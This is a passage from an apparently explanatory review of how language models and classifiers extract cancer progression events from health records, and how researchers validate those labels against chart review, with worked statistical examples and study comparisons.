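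As with abstractors' errors, small error rates per note can add up to large ones per patient. Lambert and colleagues' breast cancer test group had 4,486 notes from 140 patients, or about 32 each. One of their models had a sensitivity of 87% and a positive predictive value of 92%, or false alarms in about 1% of the notes without progression. Another had a sensitivity of 94% but a positive predictive value of 79%, or false alarms in about 4% of such notes. If the false alarms were random, a progression-free patient with 32 notes would have a 29% chance of at least one from the first model and a 71% chance from the second. Real false alarms probably cluster, so the true figures are likely lower. But when the team dated progression from the first flagged note, three of the four models that could process whole notes overestimated it, all except the one with the fewest false alarms.

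The researchers also tried to reduce false positives by training the models on a third category, for notes that mention progression without establishing it. This didn't reliably help, as positive predictive value rose from 79% to 82% in one model but fell from 92% to 78% in another.

A safer use of these classifiers is to choose which notes a person should read. In Lambert and colleagues' main comparison, the models spared reviewers from reading at least 84% of the notes. Reviewers can remove false positives, but they won't see progression in notes that the model discarded. In colorectal cancer, the better models missed 21% to 27% of the notes that reported progression, though another note may have mentioned the same event.

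### Sharing a classifier between hospitals

Some of the best-known classifiers come from Kenneth Kehl's group at Dana-Farber. *Artificial intelligence-aided clinical annotation of a large multi-cancer genomic dataset* used 31,196 scan reports and 32,311 oncologists' notes that annotators had labelled one by one under PRISSMM. The classifiers' AUROC for progression was 0.95 on scan reports and 0.92 on notes. The scores barely changed when the team tested each cancer type with a model that had not trained on it. Performance on notes varied by cancer type, with an AUROC of 0.97 in breast cancer but only 0.78 in urothelial cancer.

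The group then applied the models to about 304,000 scan reports and 233,000 notes, including those of patients with six cancers for which it had no labels. Patients died at 4.3 times the rate of other patients after a note reported progression, and at 2.0 times the rate after a scan report did. The figure for scan reports may be lower because radiologists also mention growth that oncologists decide to watch.

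Sharing the models with other hospitals could expose patients' records, because a neural network can memorise parts of its training data. To avoid this, Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, trained a "teacher" model and a "student" model. They trained the teacher on Dana-Farber's labelled records and used it to score 217,642 scan reports and 141,377 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified collection from intensive care patients at another hospital. They then trained the student to predict the teacher's scores from the MIMIC text. The student never trained on a Dana-Farber record, so the team could send it to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

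Memorial Sloan Kettering tested the student model on 24,472 of its scan reports and 40,701 of its oncologists' notes. The AUROC was above 0.90 for every outcome, including progression and response. By other measures, including the F1 score, performance on progression and response transferred somewhat better for scan reports than for notes, perhaps because radiologists write in a more uniform style. Both hospitals are large academic centres that had labelled their documents under PRISSMM. The test therefore shows that the model could label another hospital's documents, but not how it would perform in a community clinic or with a different definition of progression.

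The team also tested the privacy risk by deliberately overfitting a teacher to 100 notes and training a second model to predict whether a given note had been among them. The second model achieved an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.82). The same attack on a student achieved 0.55, close to chance, but that student had failed to learn from the overfitted teacher and gave constant answers. This result is therefore weak evidence that a working student is secure. The better argument for its security is that it never had access to the private text.

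Kehl and colleagues also tried Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose language model, as the teacher. The resulting student model had an AUROC of 0.86 for progression in Dana-Farber's notes, but 0.48, no better than chance, for whether the patient had cancer. Newer models may do better, but in 2024 a general model with written instructions was a poor substitute for thousands of labelled documents.

Memorial Sloan Kettering has since trained its own language model. In *Large language model trained on clinical oncology data predicts cancer progression*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of 0.97 for progression on 39,319 radiologists' summaries from 4,002 patients. This is a strong result for single documents, but researchers still have to combine the documents to get one progression date per patient.

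### One progression event in a language-model pipeline

A language model can process several documents at once and follow written instructions, so it can return a dated event directly. It is usually one part of a longer pipeline. *HARMON-E* (Gupta, Pramanik and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that the AI company Triomics built and tested with the data company Ontada. It processed about 180 documents per patient. About half were scanned PDFs, which the pipeline first had to convert into text.

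The next step is to choose which text to give the model. Gupta and colleagues' program cuts the notes into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then selects the passages closest in meaning to a question, which for Ruth might be "Has the cancer progressed?" It retrieves about four passages for a fact that usually appears in one place, such as a biomarker result, and 16 for an event whose mentions may be scattered.

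Systems differ in how they select the documents a model reads. *Evaluation of Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Clinical Abstraction of Electronic Health Records* (Manghnani, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tempus system that gives GPT-4o the 16 most relevant documents and prompts it to assess whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, the system sends the whole record to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts longer texts. The Mayo Clinic's system, evaluated in *RadOnc-GPT* (Holmes, Hao and colleagues, 2025), lets GPT-4o select which records to request, such as all of a patient's urology notes. Flatiron directs its model mainly to clinicians' notes. Its head of oncology research, Aaron Cohen, explains in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025) that too few documents leave out the answer, while too many lead the model to produce wrong answers.

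The prompt then gives the model a definition of progression, lists cases to exclude and specifies the form of the answer. For Ruth, it might ask for every statement of worsening with its date and an exact quotation. Suppose the model returns three candidates:

- The scan report of 20 September describes a larger tumour and a new spot in the liver.
- The oncologist's note of 27 September contains the sentence "CT last week shows progression."
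- The note from her last visit, on 12 December, contains the same sentence because the oncologist copied it from the earlier note.

Ordinary code can check a language model's answers before anyone uses them. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a pipeline that rejects an answer or queries the model again when it detects a discrepancy. A program could also discard any quotation that does not appear in the source note.

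The next step is to merge duplicates. Nference's program keeps only the earliest copy of each sentence and ignores sections headed "Past History". This would remove the December candidate here, but not if the oncologist had reworded the sentence. Gupta and colleagues' pipeline can settle conflicts by keeping the most recent or most plausible value. Keeping the most recent value makes sense for a drug dose, but the latest mention of a first progression may be a copy.

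Finally, fixed rules turn phrases such as "last week" into calendar dates by counting back from the date of the document. Counting back a week from 27 September gives 20 September, the date of the scan, so the pipeline merges the first two candidates into one event. If the December copy had remained, the same rule would have produced a second progression on 5 December, when Ruth had no scan. Under a clinician-anchored definition, the pipeline would record one progression, dated 20 September, with the oncologist's sentence as the evidence.

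Gupta and colleagues measured how much these extra steps help. Putting each patient's notes into a single GPT-4o prompt gave an average F1 score of 74% across all types of data. Their pipeline scored 86% without the merging and checking rules and 93% with them, mostly because the rules removed false entries. The single prompt was a weak baseline, though, because the team cut off the notes at 32,000 tokens, which may have removed some of the evidence.

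### What the recent studies tested

Flatiron's study, *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025), is the broadest test of extracting progression itself, covering 14 types of cancer. The language model came from Anthropic, the developer of Claude (Flatiron Health, 2025). *Large language models to extract cancer staging data from clinical documentation* (Abhyankay, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a model for extracting cancer stage by Truveta, another data company. The table compares these two studies with four of those above.

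| Study | Organisation | Test sample | Reference standard | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Flatiron (sells data) | 14 cancer types | Separate abstraction of the same charts | Progression: F1 similar to abstractors' |
| *A Deep Learning–Enabled Workflow to Estimate Real-World Progression-Free Survival* | Nference (sells data) | 100 people with breast cancer | Manual chart review | First progression, within 30 days: 88% accuracy |
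| Gupta and colleagues | Triomics and Ontada (sell software and data) | 1,125 people with melanoma | Trained abstractors | Recurrence: F1 0.84; biomarkers: F1 0.98 |
| Holmes and colleagues | Mayo Clinic | 162 people with prostate or head and neck cancer | Expert chart review | Recurrence: 93% accuracy |
| Manghnani and colleagues | Tempus (sells data) | 222 people with lung cancer | Two abstractors | Diagnosis: agreement 0.92–0.98; first treatment: 0.81–0.86 |
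| Abhyankay and colleagues | Truveta (sells data) | Notes on five cancer types | 700 labelled notes | Complete stage records: positive predictive value 0.77–1.00 |

Under its VALID framework, Flatiron compared the model and an abstractor with a separate abstraction of the same charts. It reports that the model and the abstractor gave nearly identical estimates of progression-free survival (PFS). But its public summaries give no F1 scores, so outsiders can't judge how similar the two were, and similar PFS curves can hide errors for individual patients.

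In prostate cancer, notes alone are not enough to identify progression, because doctors often track the disease by measuring the blood protein PSA. *Customization of a Large Language Model Approach*, a 2026 conference study by Magee, Ward and colleagues, therefore combined Flatiron's language model with PSA results. The database covered 374,189 patients. Among those on treatment for metastatic disease, 49% to 68% had at least one progression that a clinician had documented, depending on the stage of treatment, and 20% to 36% had at least one that appeared only in the PSA results.

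A change of treatment or death followed 41% to 57% of the first progressions documented by clinicians, but only 23% to 33% of those based on PSA alone. Some PSA events may be false, or doctors may have decided that a small rise did not yet require action. Magee and colleagues also found shorter PFS in patients with liver metastases than in those with only bone metastases. This is reassuring, but it is a weak check on the labels because the difference could appear even if many of them were wrong.

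Mayo is an academic hospital and was testing its own system. Holmes and colleagues used the same prompt for recurrence, the return of a cancer after treatment, in both prostate and head and neck cancer. They also tested the system on osteoradionecrosis, the death of jawbone after radiotherapy. The system's label differed from the original for 48 of 395 patients, and oncologists who reviewed these cases judged the original label wrong in 30 of them. But 25 of those 30 errors concerned osteoradionecrosis. In the 12 disagreements about recurrence, the oncologists judged the system correct in five and the original label correct in six, and could not decide on one. Only one oncologist reviewed each set of cases.

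Gupta and colleagues report that professional abstractors accepted 94% of 13,609 items without changes. Those items covered diagnosis, stage, surgery, radiotherapy and drugs, but not recurrence, which is the hardest outcome to extract.

Some teams now also use language models to check the extracted labels. *VISTA Architect* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to extract 15 facts for each of 1,180 people with cancers of the chest, and a separate GPT-5 judge scored the answers against the records. The judge rated every date of birth and 95% of the allergy entries correct. The judge and the extractor may make the same errors, so clinicians checked the judge's work, but only for 30 patients.

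### How programs misread charts

Negation and uncertainty can be the most damaging problems for programs that process text. Nference's program uses one model to separate definite statements from phrases such as "no evidence of progression" or "rule out progression". Without that model, accuracy per patient fell from 88% to 42%, and median PFS fell from 20 months to 7. Switching off the model that separates current events from past ones reduced accuracy to 79%. Another model checked whether a sentence was about the patient or a relative. Removing it made no difference, since doctors rarely describe a relative's progression in a patient's notes.

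Words can also be ambiguous. ConcertAI's *Training and validation of CARAai* gives the example of "stage 3", which can refer to cancer or to chronic kidney disease.

Cohen says in Borfitz's article that Flatiron's model performed less well in endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer because it confused the tests that first established advanced disease with early progression. A note from Ruth's first month of treatment might contain the phrase "has spread", referring to spread that occurred before treatment began. Nference's program ignores any progression in the first 30 days of treatment, which removes many such errors but also excludes any real progression in that period.

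Programs can also mistake planned dates for actual ones. Gupta and colleagues give an invented example in which a patient's treatment is due to end in September 2020 but stops in December 2019 because of lung inflammation. A program that copies the first end date it finds would add nine months of treatment that the patient never received. In their real data, the F1 score for the end date of a drug was 0.85, or 0.92 if they accepted dates up to seven days off. Errors in end dates matter most to researchers who use the end of treatment as a stand-in for progression.

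Recurrence dates were even harder to extract, with an F1 score of 0.77 for the exact date and about 0.89 for a date within 14 days. A scan, a biopsy and an oncologist's statement can each provide a reasonable date, so part of this error is disagreement about which one to use.

Language models can also return values that nothing in the chart supports. When neither of Tempus's abstractors had recorded a value, its system still returned one for 4.9% of ordinary items and 38.5% of biomarker items. Many of these extra values were real results from Tempus's own tests, but the abstractors were supposed to record only tests from other laboratories. A count of extra values therefore includes both invented values and real findings that the rules exclude. Asking the model for a quotation helps to separate the two, but a program can confirm only that the quoted words are in the note, so someone still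 has to judge whether they support the label.

Missing information is as much of a problem as false information. Abhyankay and colleagues report that most of their model's errors were omissions, and Gupta and colleagues' pipeline missed about a quarter of the recurrence data. Some evidence is also missing from the documents the program is given. In the Nference study, median progression-free survival was 30 months using scan reports alone and 23 months using clinical notes alone. Patients sometimes had scans elsewhere, and only their doctors' notes mentioned the results, so a better language model would not recover those scan reports.

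### Why good scores on stage don't carry over to progression

Companies often report accuracy averaged over many kinds of data, most of which are easier to extract than progression. Gupta and colleagues used the same patients, pipeline and abstraction procedures for all the data they extracted, so the results for different variables can be compared. Sensitivity was 97% for biomarkers and 96% for stage, but 74% for recurrence. The average F1 score across 103 variables, 0.93, is therefore a poor guide to performance on recurrence. Tempus's results for lung cancer follow a similar pattern, with the lowest agreement on the first treatment, which depends on the order of events. Its study did not test progression.

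A biomarker result usually appears in a laboratory report in a standard form. Abhyankay and colleagues found that their model generally did better on pathology reports, which have a more consistent structure, than on clinical notes and scan reports. If doctors copy a biomarker result into 20 later notes, the program also has 20 more chances to find it. Copying makes progression harder to extract correctly, because each repeated sentence may look like a new event.

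To identify progression, a program must also compare the patient's condition with an earlier state, follow the oncologist when the radiologist disagrees, and choose which of several dates to use as the date of progression. To correctly label a patient progression-free, it must not falsely detect progression in any document it examines. Near-perfect accuracy in extracting stage doesn't show that a program can do any of these tasks.

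### When a new model changes the labels

Changing the extraction program can change the labels, even if the charts and the label definitions stay the same. *SIFTING* (2026) tested how well several language models could extract the T stage, which describes the size and extent of the main tumour, from radiology reports of lung cancer. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 92% across models. A data company that replaces one model with another may therefore change many labels at once.

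A new prompt can have a similar effect. Flatiron's team found that the model was confusing initial tests with early progression, and gave both the model and the abstractors better context. This correction should make the labels more accurate, but it can also create a false trend. Suppose that true median PFS is 12 months, with a constant risk of progression or death, and that the old prompt gives a random 10% of patients a false progression in the first month. Measured median PFS would be about 10.2 months. If the company then used the corrected prompt only for newly treated patients, their median PFS would appear nearly two months longer than that of earlier patients, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the difference to a new drug.

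To avoid this, researchers need to label everyone in a comparison with the same model and prompt, and record which versions they used. This is easier when they run the model on their own computers, as *SIFTING* and *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* did with versions of Llama 3.3. A company that relies on another firm's hosted model may lose access to the old version, but before the switch it can run both versions on the same charts and count how many events and dates change. Two versions can have the same overall F1 score while making mistakes in different patients, so comparing only those scores could miss the problem.

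## Validating extracted labels against chart review

An F1 score that a company measured on its own test charts may not apply to a study that uses different patients or a newer version of the program. To find out how accurate the labels in their own study are, researchers have to compare some of them with the charts. The same labels can appear to capture 95% of progressions or 82%, depending on which charts the researchers read and how they calculate the percentages.

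### Settling the rules first

The planned use of the labels determines which errors matter most. Suppose a study compares the share of patients who progress within a year on two drugs, and the true shares are 20% and 40%. A program that misses a fifth of the progressions in each group, but flags no false ones, would find 16% and 32%. Both shares are too low, but their ratio is still one half. If the program also flagged 5% of the patients who had not progressed, the shares would be 20% and 35%, and the ratio would be 0.57. The FDA explains in its 2024 guidance that high specificity may be more important than high sensitivity for a study like this. A researcher estimating median progression-free survival (PFS) in a single group needs both, as well as accurate dates.

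The reference standard has to match the definition of the outcome. A careful second reading of the chart is enough if progression means an oncologist's written judgement, but reviewers need the scans if the study reports progression under RECIST.

The records available to the reviewers also matter. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a breast cancer study, recommends that future comparisons give the program and the reviewers identical source data, so that any difference reflects their performance. This is the right design for improving a program, but a researcher who wants to know how many progressions the labels miss should let the reviewers read everything available, including scanned letters that the program never received.

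Researchers should also decide in advance how close two dates must be to count as a match, because a team that decides after seeing the results could choose a window that makes its labels look more accurate. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, the accuracy of exact dates ranged from 40% to 95% across types of data, and allowing a one-month window raised it by up to 45 percentage points.

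The program should stay fixed during the review. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset drawn from hospital discharge summaries, froze its pipeline before three doctors began the final validation, and did not correct the extractions they reviewed. If a team adjusts its prompt each time a reviewer finds a mistake, the final score mixes results from several versions of the program and does not measure the performance of any one version.

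Everyday practice is often less formal. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinical researchers who tried a language-model abstraction tool preferred quick, improvised checks that helped them improve their instructions. One described checking five charts at a time. Such checks are a sensible way to find faults in a prompt, but they measure accuracy poorly. If a check of five charts finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 45%.

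### Choosing and reading the charts

Reviewers can read a random sample of all the charts, or separate random samples of the charts the program flagged and those it did not. Either design works if the analysis accounts for it. A sample of the charts that are easiest to obtain is worse, because those charts may also be easier to label.

The number of charts a validation study needs depends on the performance measure. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* calculated a minimum of 171 cases for each section of the summaries (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.06²), based on an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of error of 6 percentage points. This calculation works for overall accuracy, but sensitivity depends only on the patients who had the event. If 22% of patients have progressed, a random sample of 171 charts contains about 38 of them, and the margin of error for a sensitivity of about 82% would be around 12 points.

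Reviewers should label each chart before they see the program's answer. A reviewer who has already read "progressed, 20 September" may look for a sentence that supports it and overlook an earlier progression. The doctors who checked *MIMIC-Note-Extract* compared the extractions with the source text side by side, which is an efficient way to check stated values but less suited to finding what a program has left out.

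The FDA also recommends that researchers consider hiding the patient's treatment from reviewers, by masking the study question or redacting the drug names. A reviewer who expects a new drug to work may otherwise read an ambiguous note more favourably. Redaction is difficult in oncology because clinicians often report a progression and name the failed drug in the same sentence. Where redaction would remove too much, researchers can at least withhold the study's hypothesis.

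Adjudicating only the charts on which the program and an existing label differ can raise the program's score but not lower it, because each decision either leaves the score unchanged or turns an apparent error into a correct answer. In the Mayo Clinic study by Holmes and colleagues, the system matched the original labels for 347 of 395 patients, or 88%. Adding the 30 disagreements in which oncologists found the original label wrong would give 95%, but the system and the original label may both be wrong for some of the 347 patients on whom they agreed.

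### From 400 charts to 10,000 patients

Suppose a program labels 10,000 patients and flags 2,000 as having progressed. Reviewers read a random 200 of the flagged charts and confirm progression in 180. They also read a random 200 of the 8,000 unflagged charts and find 10 progressions that the program missed.

Pooling the 400 charts gives 190 patients who had progressed, of whom the program flagged 180, for an apparent sensitivity of 95%. This figure is wrong because the reviewers read one in ten of the flagged charts but only one in 40 of the unflagged ones, so the sample contains too few missed events. To correct this, each chart has to count for the number of patients it represents:

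| | Charts read | Progressed on review | Patients per chart | Estimated progressions in the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (2,000 patients) | 200 | 180 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Not flagged (8,000 patients) | 200 | 10 | 40 | 400 |

The program therefore found about 1,800 of 2,200 progressions, a sensitivity of 82%. Although weighting lowers sensitivity, it raises specificity from 90% in the pooled sample (190 of 210) to 97% in the cohort (7,600 of 7,800). The positive predictive value of 90% and the negative predictive value of 95% need no weighting, because each comes from only one of the two samples.

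The sensitivity estimate of 82% is also imprecise because it depends heavily on the ten missed events. Ten out of 200 is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%. Among 8,000 unflagged patients, that interval corresponds to about 220 to 720 missed progressions, which puts sensitivity between 71% and 89%.

Reading more flagged charts would barely narrow the range, because little of the uncertainty comes from the flagged group. Reading 800 unflagged charts instead of 200, and finding 40 missed events among them, would narrow it to about 77% to 86%. Flatiron's abstractors needed 18 minutes per chart in lung cancer, and at that rate the 600 extra charts would take 180 hours.

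A simple random sample of 400 patients would need no weighting and would measure sensitivity about as precisely as the original design. But it would include only about 80 flagged charts, so the estimate of positive predictive value would be less precise.

### Reading only the flagged charts

Reviewing only the flagged charts saves time, since most unflagged charts contain no event, but it can't show how many events were missed. In the example, reviewing the 200 flagged charts would give the positive predictive value of 90% but not the sensitivity, which would be 96% if 1% of the unflagged patients had progressed and 53% if 20% had.

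A program can raise its positive predictive value by flagging only the clearest cases, but it then misses more progressions and becomes less useful. If it flagged only 500 cases and was right about 490 of them, its positive predictive value would rise to 98%, while it would find only 22% of the 2,200 progressions.

The FDA accepts that a high positive predictive value may be enough when missed events are a negligible concern. It considers that measure inadequate on its own for outcomes such as the worsening of a condition, which would include cancer progression. Events and non-events are both common for these outcomes, and a definition is likely to produce many false positives and false negatives.

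Leaving out blank answers creates a similar problem. When both of Tempus's abstractors had recorded a value for an item, the language model tested by Manghnani and colleagues returned one 90% of the time, and the agreement figures cover only those items. If a model agrees with an abstractor on 81% of the items it answers but leaves a tenth of all items blank, counting the blanks as disagreements lowers agreement to 73%.

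### Subgroups, sites and new versions

A model with an overall sensitivity of 82% could have a sensitivity of 90% at one clinic and 60% at another. Flatiron Health's *Fairness by design* (2025) checked for such differences between patient groups in a language model that extracted breast cancer diagnoses and their dates. According to Borfitz, sensitivity was higher for Black patients than for White patients, and positive predictive value was higher for Latinx patients. Sensitivity was lower for patients aged 75 or over than for younger ones. Flatiron's Aaron Cohen suggests that some older patients spend the winter in another state and see a different doctor there, which leaves gaps in their records. Improving the prompt would not correct errors caused by missing notes.

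A sample drawn from all patients may include too few charts from a small subgroup to estimate its miss rate precisely. If 40 of the 200 unflagged charts came from one clinic and four of them contained a missed progression, the estimated miss rate there would be 10%, but the confidence interval would run from 4% to 23%. Researchers who need a more precise estimate for that clinic should draw more charts from it and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling, as in the main example.

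Label errors that differ between treatment groups can create a false difference between drugs. The FDA points out that doctors may monitor patients differently depending on the treatment, so hiding the treatment from chart reviewers does not guarantee equal error rates. Researchers may then need to measure accuracy separately in each group.

Extracted labels need another chart review when the prompt or model changes, and may need one when doctors change how they diagnose or document the disease. The charts that the team used to improve the program are no longer a fair test of it, because the new version may fit their particular wording. A fresh random sample avoids this problem. The team can still use the old charts to check that a change has not reintroduced errors that an earlier version fixed.

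### Flatiron's VALID framework

VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data) is Flatiron's published method for checking machine-extracted data. It combines a comparison with human abstractors, automated checks for inconsistent or implausible data, and replication of analyses whose results are already known. Estevez, Singh and colleagues described it in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, a 2025 preprint that a journal published in 2026.

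To compare the language model with humans, Flatiron has one abstractor read the charts to create the reference standard, then scores both the model and a second abstractor against it. Cohen explains in Borfitz's article that researchers who assume the human is always right will miss the cases where the model was right and the human wrong.

The agreement between two abstractors helps in interpreting the model's agreement with the reference abstractor. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, each abstractor is wrong about 10% of patients, the model is wrong about 5%, and all their errors are independent. The model will match the reference for 86% of patients, and the second abstractor will match it for 82%. The model's higher score suggests that it is more accurate than the second abstractor and that many of its disagreements with the reference are due to errors in the reference. Without the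 82% for comparison, a reader might conclude that the model is wrong about one patient in seven.

That conclusion depends on the model's errors being independent of the abstractors' errors. Flatiron prompts its model with the guidance it developed for its abstractors, and Cohen says that the model and the abstractors tend to struggle with the same cases. If they also make the same mistakes in those cases, the model's score will be too high, and duplicate abstraction won't reveal it.

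The automated checks look for combinations of values that are impossible or unlikely. Cohen (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, warns that a date only a few days wrong can put events out of sequence, even when each variable scores well on its own. For example, if a program dated Ruth's diagnosis to 10 April 2023, after her first infusion on 1 April, a simple rule would catch the error. But if the program dated her progression to 10 August instead of 20 September, the events would still be in order, and the rule would miss an error of almost six weeks.

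Replication repeats a known analysis with the extracted data. Cohen gives two reasons for this step: accuracy across a whole cohort may not hold for patients on a particular drug, and small errors in several variables can add up when a study uses them together. For example, a researcher may select patients by stage and mutation, group them by first treatment and measure survival from the date of diagnosis, and an error in any of these variables can change the result.

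### VALID in prostate cancer

Flatiron's staff applied the framework to prostate cancer in two 2026 conference studies. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer ... Dataset* (Ward, Qian and colleagues) used American records, and *Extending the Validation of Accuracy ... Framework Globally* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues) used British ones. Both looked at when doctors first diagnosed the cancer and when it became metastatic. The American study also tested whether the model could identify castration-resistant cancer, which grows even though treatment has lowered the patient's testosterone.

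| | Ward and colleagues (US) | Lhoste and colleagues (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the extracted dataset | 373,524 | 13,901 |
| Patients in each doubly abstracted test set | 349–500 | 587 |
| F1 gap to abstractors, first diagnosis | 2.10 points | Within 2.6 points |
| F1 gap to abstractors, metastatic diagnosis | 2.11 points | Within 2.3 points |
| F1 gap to abstractors, castration resistance | 0.52 points | – |
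| Median survival with hormone-blocking drugs, extracted v. abstracted data | 25.3 v. 24.4 months | 44.8 v. 42.3 months |
| Median survival in another treatment group, extracted v. abstracted data | 15.8 v. 15.9 months | 37.1 v. 37.0 months |

(The British survival times run from the diagnosis of metastatic disease, so they are not comparable with the American ones.)

The gaps are small, but the study summaries give neither the F1 scores nor confidence intervals for the gaps. A two-point gap could mean 97% against 99%, or 62% against 64%. Test sets of this size also make the estimates imprecise. As a rough guide, if exactly one of the model and the abstractor was right for 10% of 400 patients, a two-point accuracy gap in the abstractor's favour would have a 95% confidence interval from about one point in the model's favour to five points in the abstractor's.

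In one plausibility check based on clinical knowledge, Ward and colleagues counted patients who received more than one line of treatment for metastatic cancer that was still hormone-sensitive. Such patients should be fairly uncommon, because a cancer that grows despite hormone treatment usually counts as castration-resistant. Their share was 3.3 percentage points higher in the extracted data than in the abstracted data. The model may have recorded extra lines of treatment or dated the change to castration resistance too late, or the two datasets may have covered different patients.

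Lhoste and colleagues found that 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had undergone surgery to remove the whole prostate, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer had come back later. This pattern is plausible because surgeons seldom perform the operation once the cancer has spread. A model that often mixed up the two groups would probably not have produced it.

The British study also compared the extracted data with the national cancer registry, a source outside Flatiron. One-year survival among patients with stage IV disease was 84.3% in the registry and 85.4% in the extracted data. The share of patients whose cancer was metastatic at diagnosis in 2021 was 16.4% in the registry and 18.6% in the extracted data. Some of these differences may reflect which hospitals supplied records to Flatiron. The comparison is still valuable because the registry figures did not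 depend on Flatiron's abstraction rules.

Hankinson (2026), a clinical director at Flatiron, calls the American survival results "clinically interchangeable" in *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research* and says the framework lets Flatiron answer confidently when drug companies ask whether the data suit an external control arm. This claim goes further than the evidence, because similar survival in extracted and abstracted data does not show that either is comparable with data from a trial, where follow-up and definitions differ.

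These two studies did not test progression dates. Magee and colleagues applied VALID to progression in the American prostate data. Hankinson reports that the share of patients with at least one recorded progression rose from 53% during first treatment of hormone-sensitive disease to 77% during later treatment of castration-resistant disease. That rise is plausible, but Hankinson gives no F1 score for progression.

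### What matching results can hide

Flatiron used replication before it adopted language models. *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Benedum, Sondhi and colleagues, 2023) drew on the records of 186,313 people with lung cancer. Nine machine-learning models, trained on abstractors' labels, extracted facts such as stage, mutations and treatment. The team then ran each analysis twice, once with the abstracted data and once with the extracted data. The study is still a clear example of replication, though its models are now mainly of historical interest.

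One analysis compared patients with and without a rearrangement of the gene ROS1, a rare change that some drugs target. The other compared two chemotherapy combinations, one of which included the drug bevacizumab.

| Benedum and colleagues | Abstracted data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a ROS1 rearrangement | 349 | 367 |
| Their median survival | 19.6 months | 18.2 months |
| Median survival without the rearrangement | 11.3 months | 11.1 months |
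| Hazard ratio for death, ROS1 (unadjusted) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Hazard ratio for death, ROS1 (adjusted) | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Hazard ratio for death, with v. without bevacizumab | 0.90 | 0.88 |

All the results differed by less than 8% between the datasets, and the researchers reached the same conclusions from both. However, neither dataset showed a clear difference between the two chemotherapy combinations (confidence intervals 0.75 to 1.08 and 0.74 to 1.06), and two datasets can easily agree on an inconclusive result. Benedum and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to establish a difference.

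The models also did not determine the main outcome, because the dates of death in both datasets came from Flatiron's composite mortality variable. The study therefore tested whether the models put the right patients into each group and set the correct start of follow-up, but not whether they can extract an outcome such as progression. The researchers also note that the patients were not independent of those used to develop the models.

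The extracted and abstracted groups can be similar in size even when the models misclassify many patients. The extracted ROS1 group had only 18 more patients than the abstracted one. The models could have found all 349 abstracted patients and added 18 others, or missed 50 and added 68. Even in the second case, the two groups could have similar survival, especially if the wrongly added patients resembled the missed ones.

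Survival curves can hide label errors that cancel out. Suppose a program misses one patient's progression in month 3 and gives another patient a false progression in the same month. If researchers follow both patients for the same length of time, the Kaplan-Meier curve does not change. But if the two patients took different drugs, the missed progression would make one drug's curve too high, and the false progression would make the other's too low. A model trained to predict individual progression would also be trained on both wrong labels.

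If extracted data can't reproduce a well-established difference in survival, something is probably wrong with the labels or the choice of patients. Reproducing the difference is less informative. The labels may be good enough for that analysis, but researchers still need patient-level error rates before using them for a different one.

### As good as which human?

Whether a model appears to perform as well as a person can depend on which person it is compared with. *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026) provides an example from outside chart review. Two human raters and a language model looked for the names of patient cohorts in 199 records of scientific papers. The model's F1 score was 0.82 against one rater and 0.65 against the other, while the two raters scored 0.69 against each other.

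The researchers also scored the model on the 176 records on which the raters agreed. It produced no false positives and found 77% of the names, giving an F1 score of 0.87, higher than its score against either rater. These records were probably easier, so a reference standard made only from agreed cases gives little information about how a model handles cases that people find hard.

VALID compares models with trained abstractors, usually current or former oncology nurses or tumour registrars. This is a demanding comparison when the abstractors are careful and have enough time, but if they are rushed, a model can match them without having improved. Agreement between abstractors therefore has to be measured again when a company extends the method to another country. Flatiron Health's *A framework for evaluating performance of LLM based extraction* (2025) describes a system that lets two experts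 independently abstract the same British or German records.

Studies should report the model's score, the abstractor's score and the gap between them. Matching a human abstractor may be the wrong target. If a careful abstractor finds 80% of progressions, a model that matches that rate misses one in five, and a study that needs 90% sensitivity can't use either set of labels without correction.

### A language model as judge

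The *VISTA Architect* study evaluated a Stanford University system that prepares case summaries for meetings of cancer specialists. It estimates that a clinician needs 40 to 60 minutes per patient to establish the right answers, or roughly 800 to 1,200 hours for all 1,180 patients in the study. The study therefore used GPT-5 instead of clinicians to score the 15 extracted facts against each patient's original record.

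The judge rated 17,063 of 17,700 answers correct, or 96.4% (95% confidence interval 96.1% to 96.7%). That interval accounts for chance in the choice of patients but not for mistakes by the judge. To check for mistakes, a clinician reviewed 480 of the judge's decisions, covering 16 facts for each of 30 randomly chosen patients. The clinician agreed with 95.4%, was uncertain about 4.6% and disagreed with none. The judge flagged all six extraction failures in the sample.

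This suggests that the judge made few obvious mistakes. With no disagreements in 480, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 0.8%, so if the clinician was right to agree each time, the true accuracy is unlikely to be much more than a percentage point lower than reported. The uncertain cases could lower it further. If all of them were errors that the judge had passed, and the rest of the cohort was similar, accuracy would be about 92%. Six failures are also too few to show which kinds of error the judge tends to miss.

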